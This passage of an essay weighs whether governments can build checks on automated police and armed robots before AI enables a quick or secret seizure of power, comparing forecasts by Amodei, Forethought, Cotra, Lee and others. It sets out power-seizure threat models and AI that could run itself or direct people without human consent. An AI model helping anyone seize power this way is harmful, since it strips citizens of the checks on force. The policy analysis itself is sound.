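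Legislators could try to slow the replacement of soldiers and police by restricting robots. Binder thinks regulation would delay an automated economy but not stop it, because factories would move to a neighboring state if one US state banned the robots, and China might keep them if the United States gave them up. His argument is weaker for police robots, which have to be in the country they police. A ruler could still import them, but a ban would make the purchase illegal and easier to notice.

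### Who thinks there is time

Amodei calls the mismatch between the pace of AI and the pace of politics "very painful" and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. But he is optimistic about the present moment. He says that clear evidence of risk, early signs of AI's economic effects and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action, and that sensible policies could pass much faster than usual.

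Amodei's forecasts leave little time, however. He expects what he calls powerful AI if current trends continue for a year or two. With a head start of one year, a plain ban started today would have about a 15% chance of being ready in the fast case. He wants policies on AI safety in general to address the dangers emerging now and lay foundations for a stronger response later, but he wants protections against autonomous weapons and surveillance in advance, because a seizure of power could happen quickly or in secret. I think checks on force should also be built in advance, since the danger may be visible only briefly before it is too late. Amodei runs a company that sells AI to governments and has sued one of them, so he has an interest in the outcome, though it is hard to say in which direction.

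Forethought wants people to work now on measures that don't need a constitutional change. It argues that this is easier than it looks, because AI companies are already writing rules for their models' behavior and Congress passes a defence bill every year. In the main table, the quickest measures also have the best odds, which supports this order of priorities. Forethought also lists drafting new constitutions as a speculative project, in case AI causes enough disruption for countries to want them.

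Forethought also wants someone to design a government-run AI project in advance, with several bodies sharing control, outside audits and an end date for its powers. If a government starts such a project, it will probably be in a crisis and use whatever plan is available. One precedent Forethought cites is the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. As Forethought understands it, the federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. That law passed within a year of Hiroshima, but the weapon it controlled already existed.

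Forethought concedes that some of its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI. It worries that a democracy that falls too far behind its rivals may not survive, so it prefers rules that weaken the armed forces very little. A lock that needs three people's codes would meet that standard for domestic police robots, because a few minutes' delay in policing rarely affects the outcome of a war.

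European specialists are less hopeful. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey that asked experts about the future of European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next decade. Most also thought strong global treaties or governing bodies by 2030 were highly desirable but much less probable. They were judging AI regulation as a whole, and checks on a government's own use of force would probably be harder to agree on.

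Other forecasters expect decades. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee's median for AI that could keep itself running without people is 50 years, and the LEAP panel's median for AGI is 2050. The panel's date and the slow lag together would leave nearly 40 years, more than the 28 it took to lower the US voting age. That would be enough for almost any check in this comparison, if people kept working on it. But Lee's 50 years is for a harder milestone than replacing the police, and he accepts that AI could run a society by directing human workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. A ruler could direct people in the same way, although they could still refuse.

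Cotra thinks milestones easier than full self-sufficiency will matter more for policy, and she would like someone to track how many people the AI industry still depends on. Governments or researchers could do the same for enforcement by counting the operators, mechanics and commanders a country's armed robots need. If that number fell steadily, legislators could tell that they were running out of time to build checks, whatever the forecasts.
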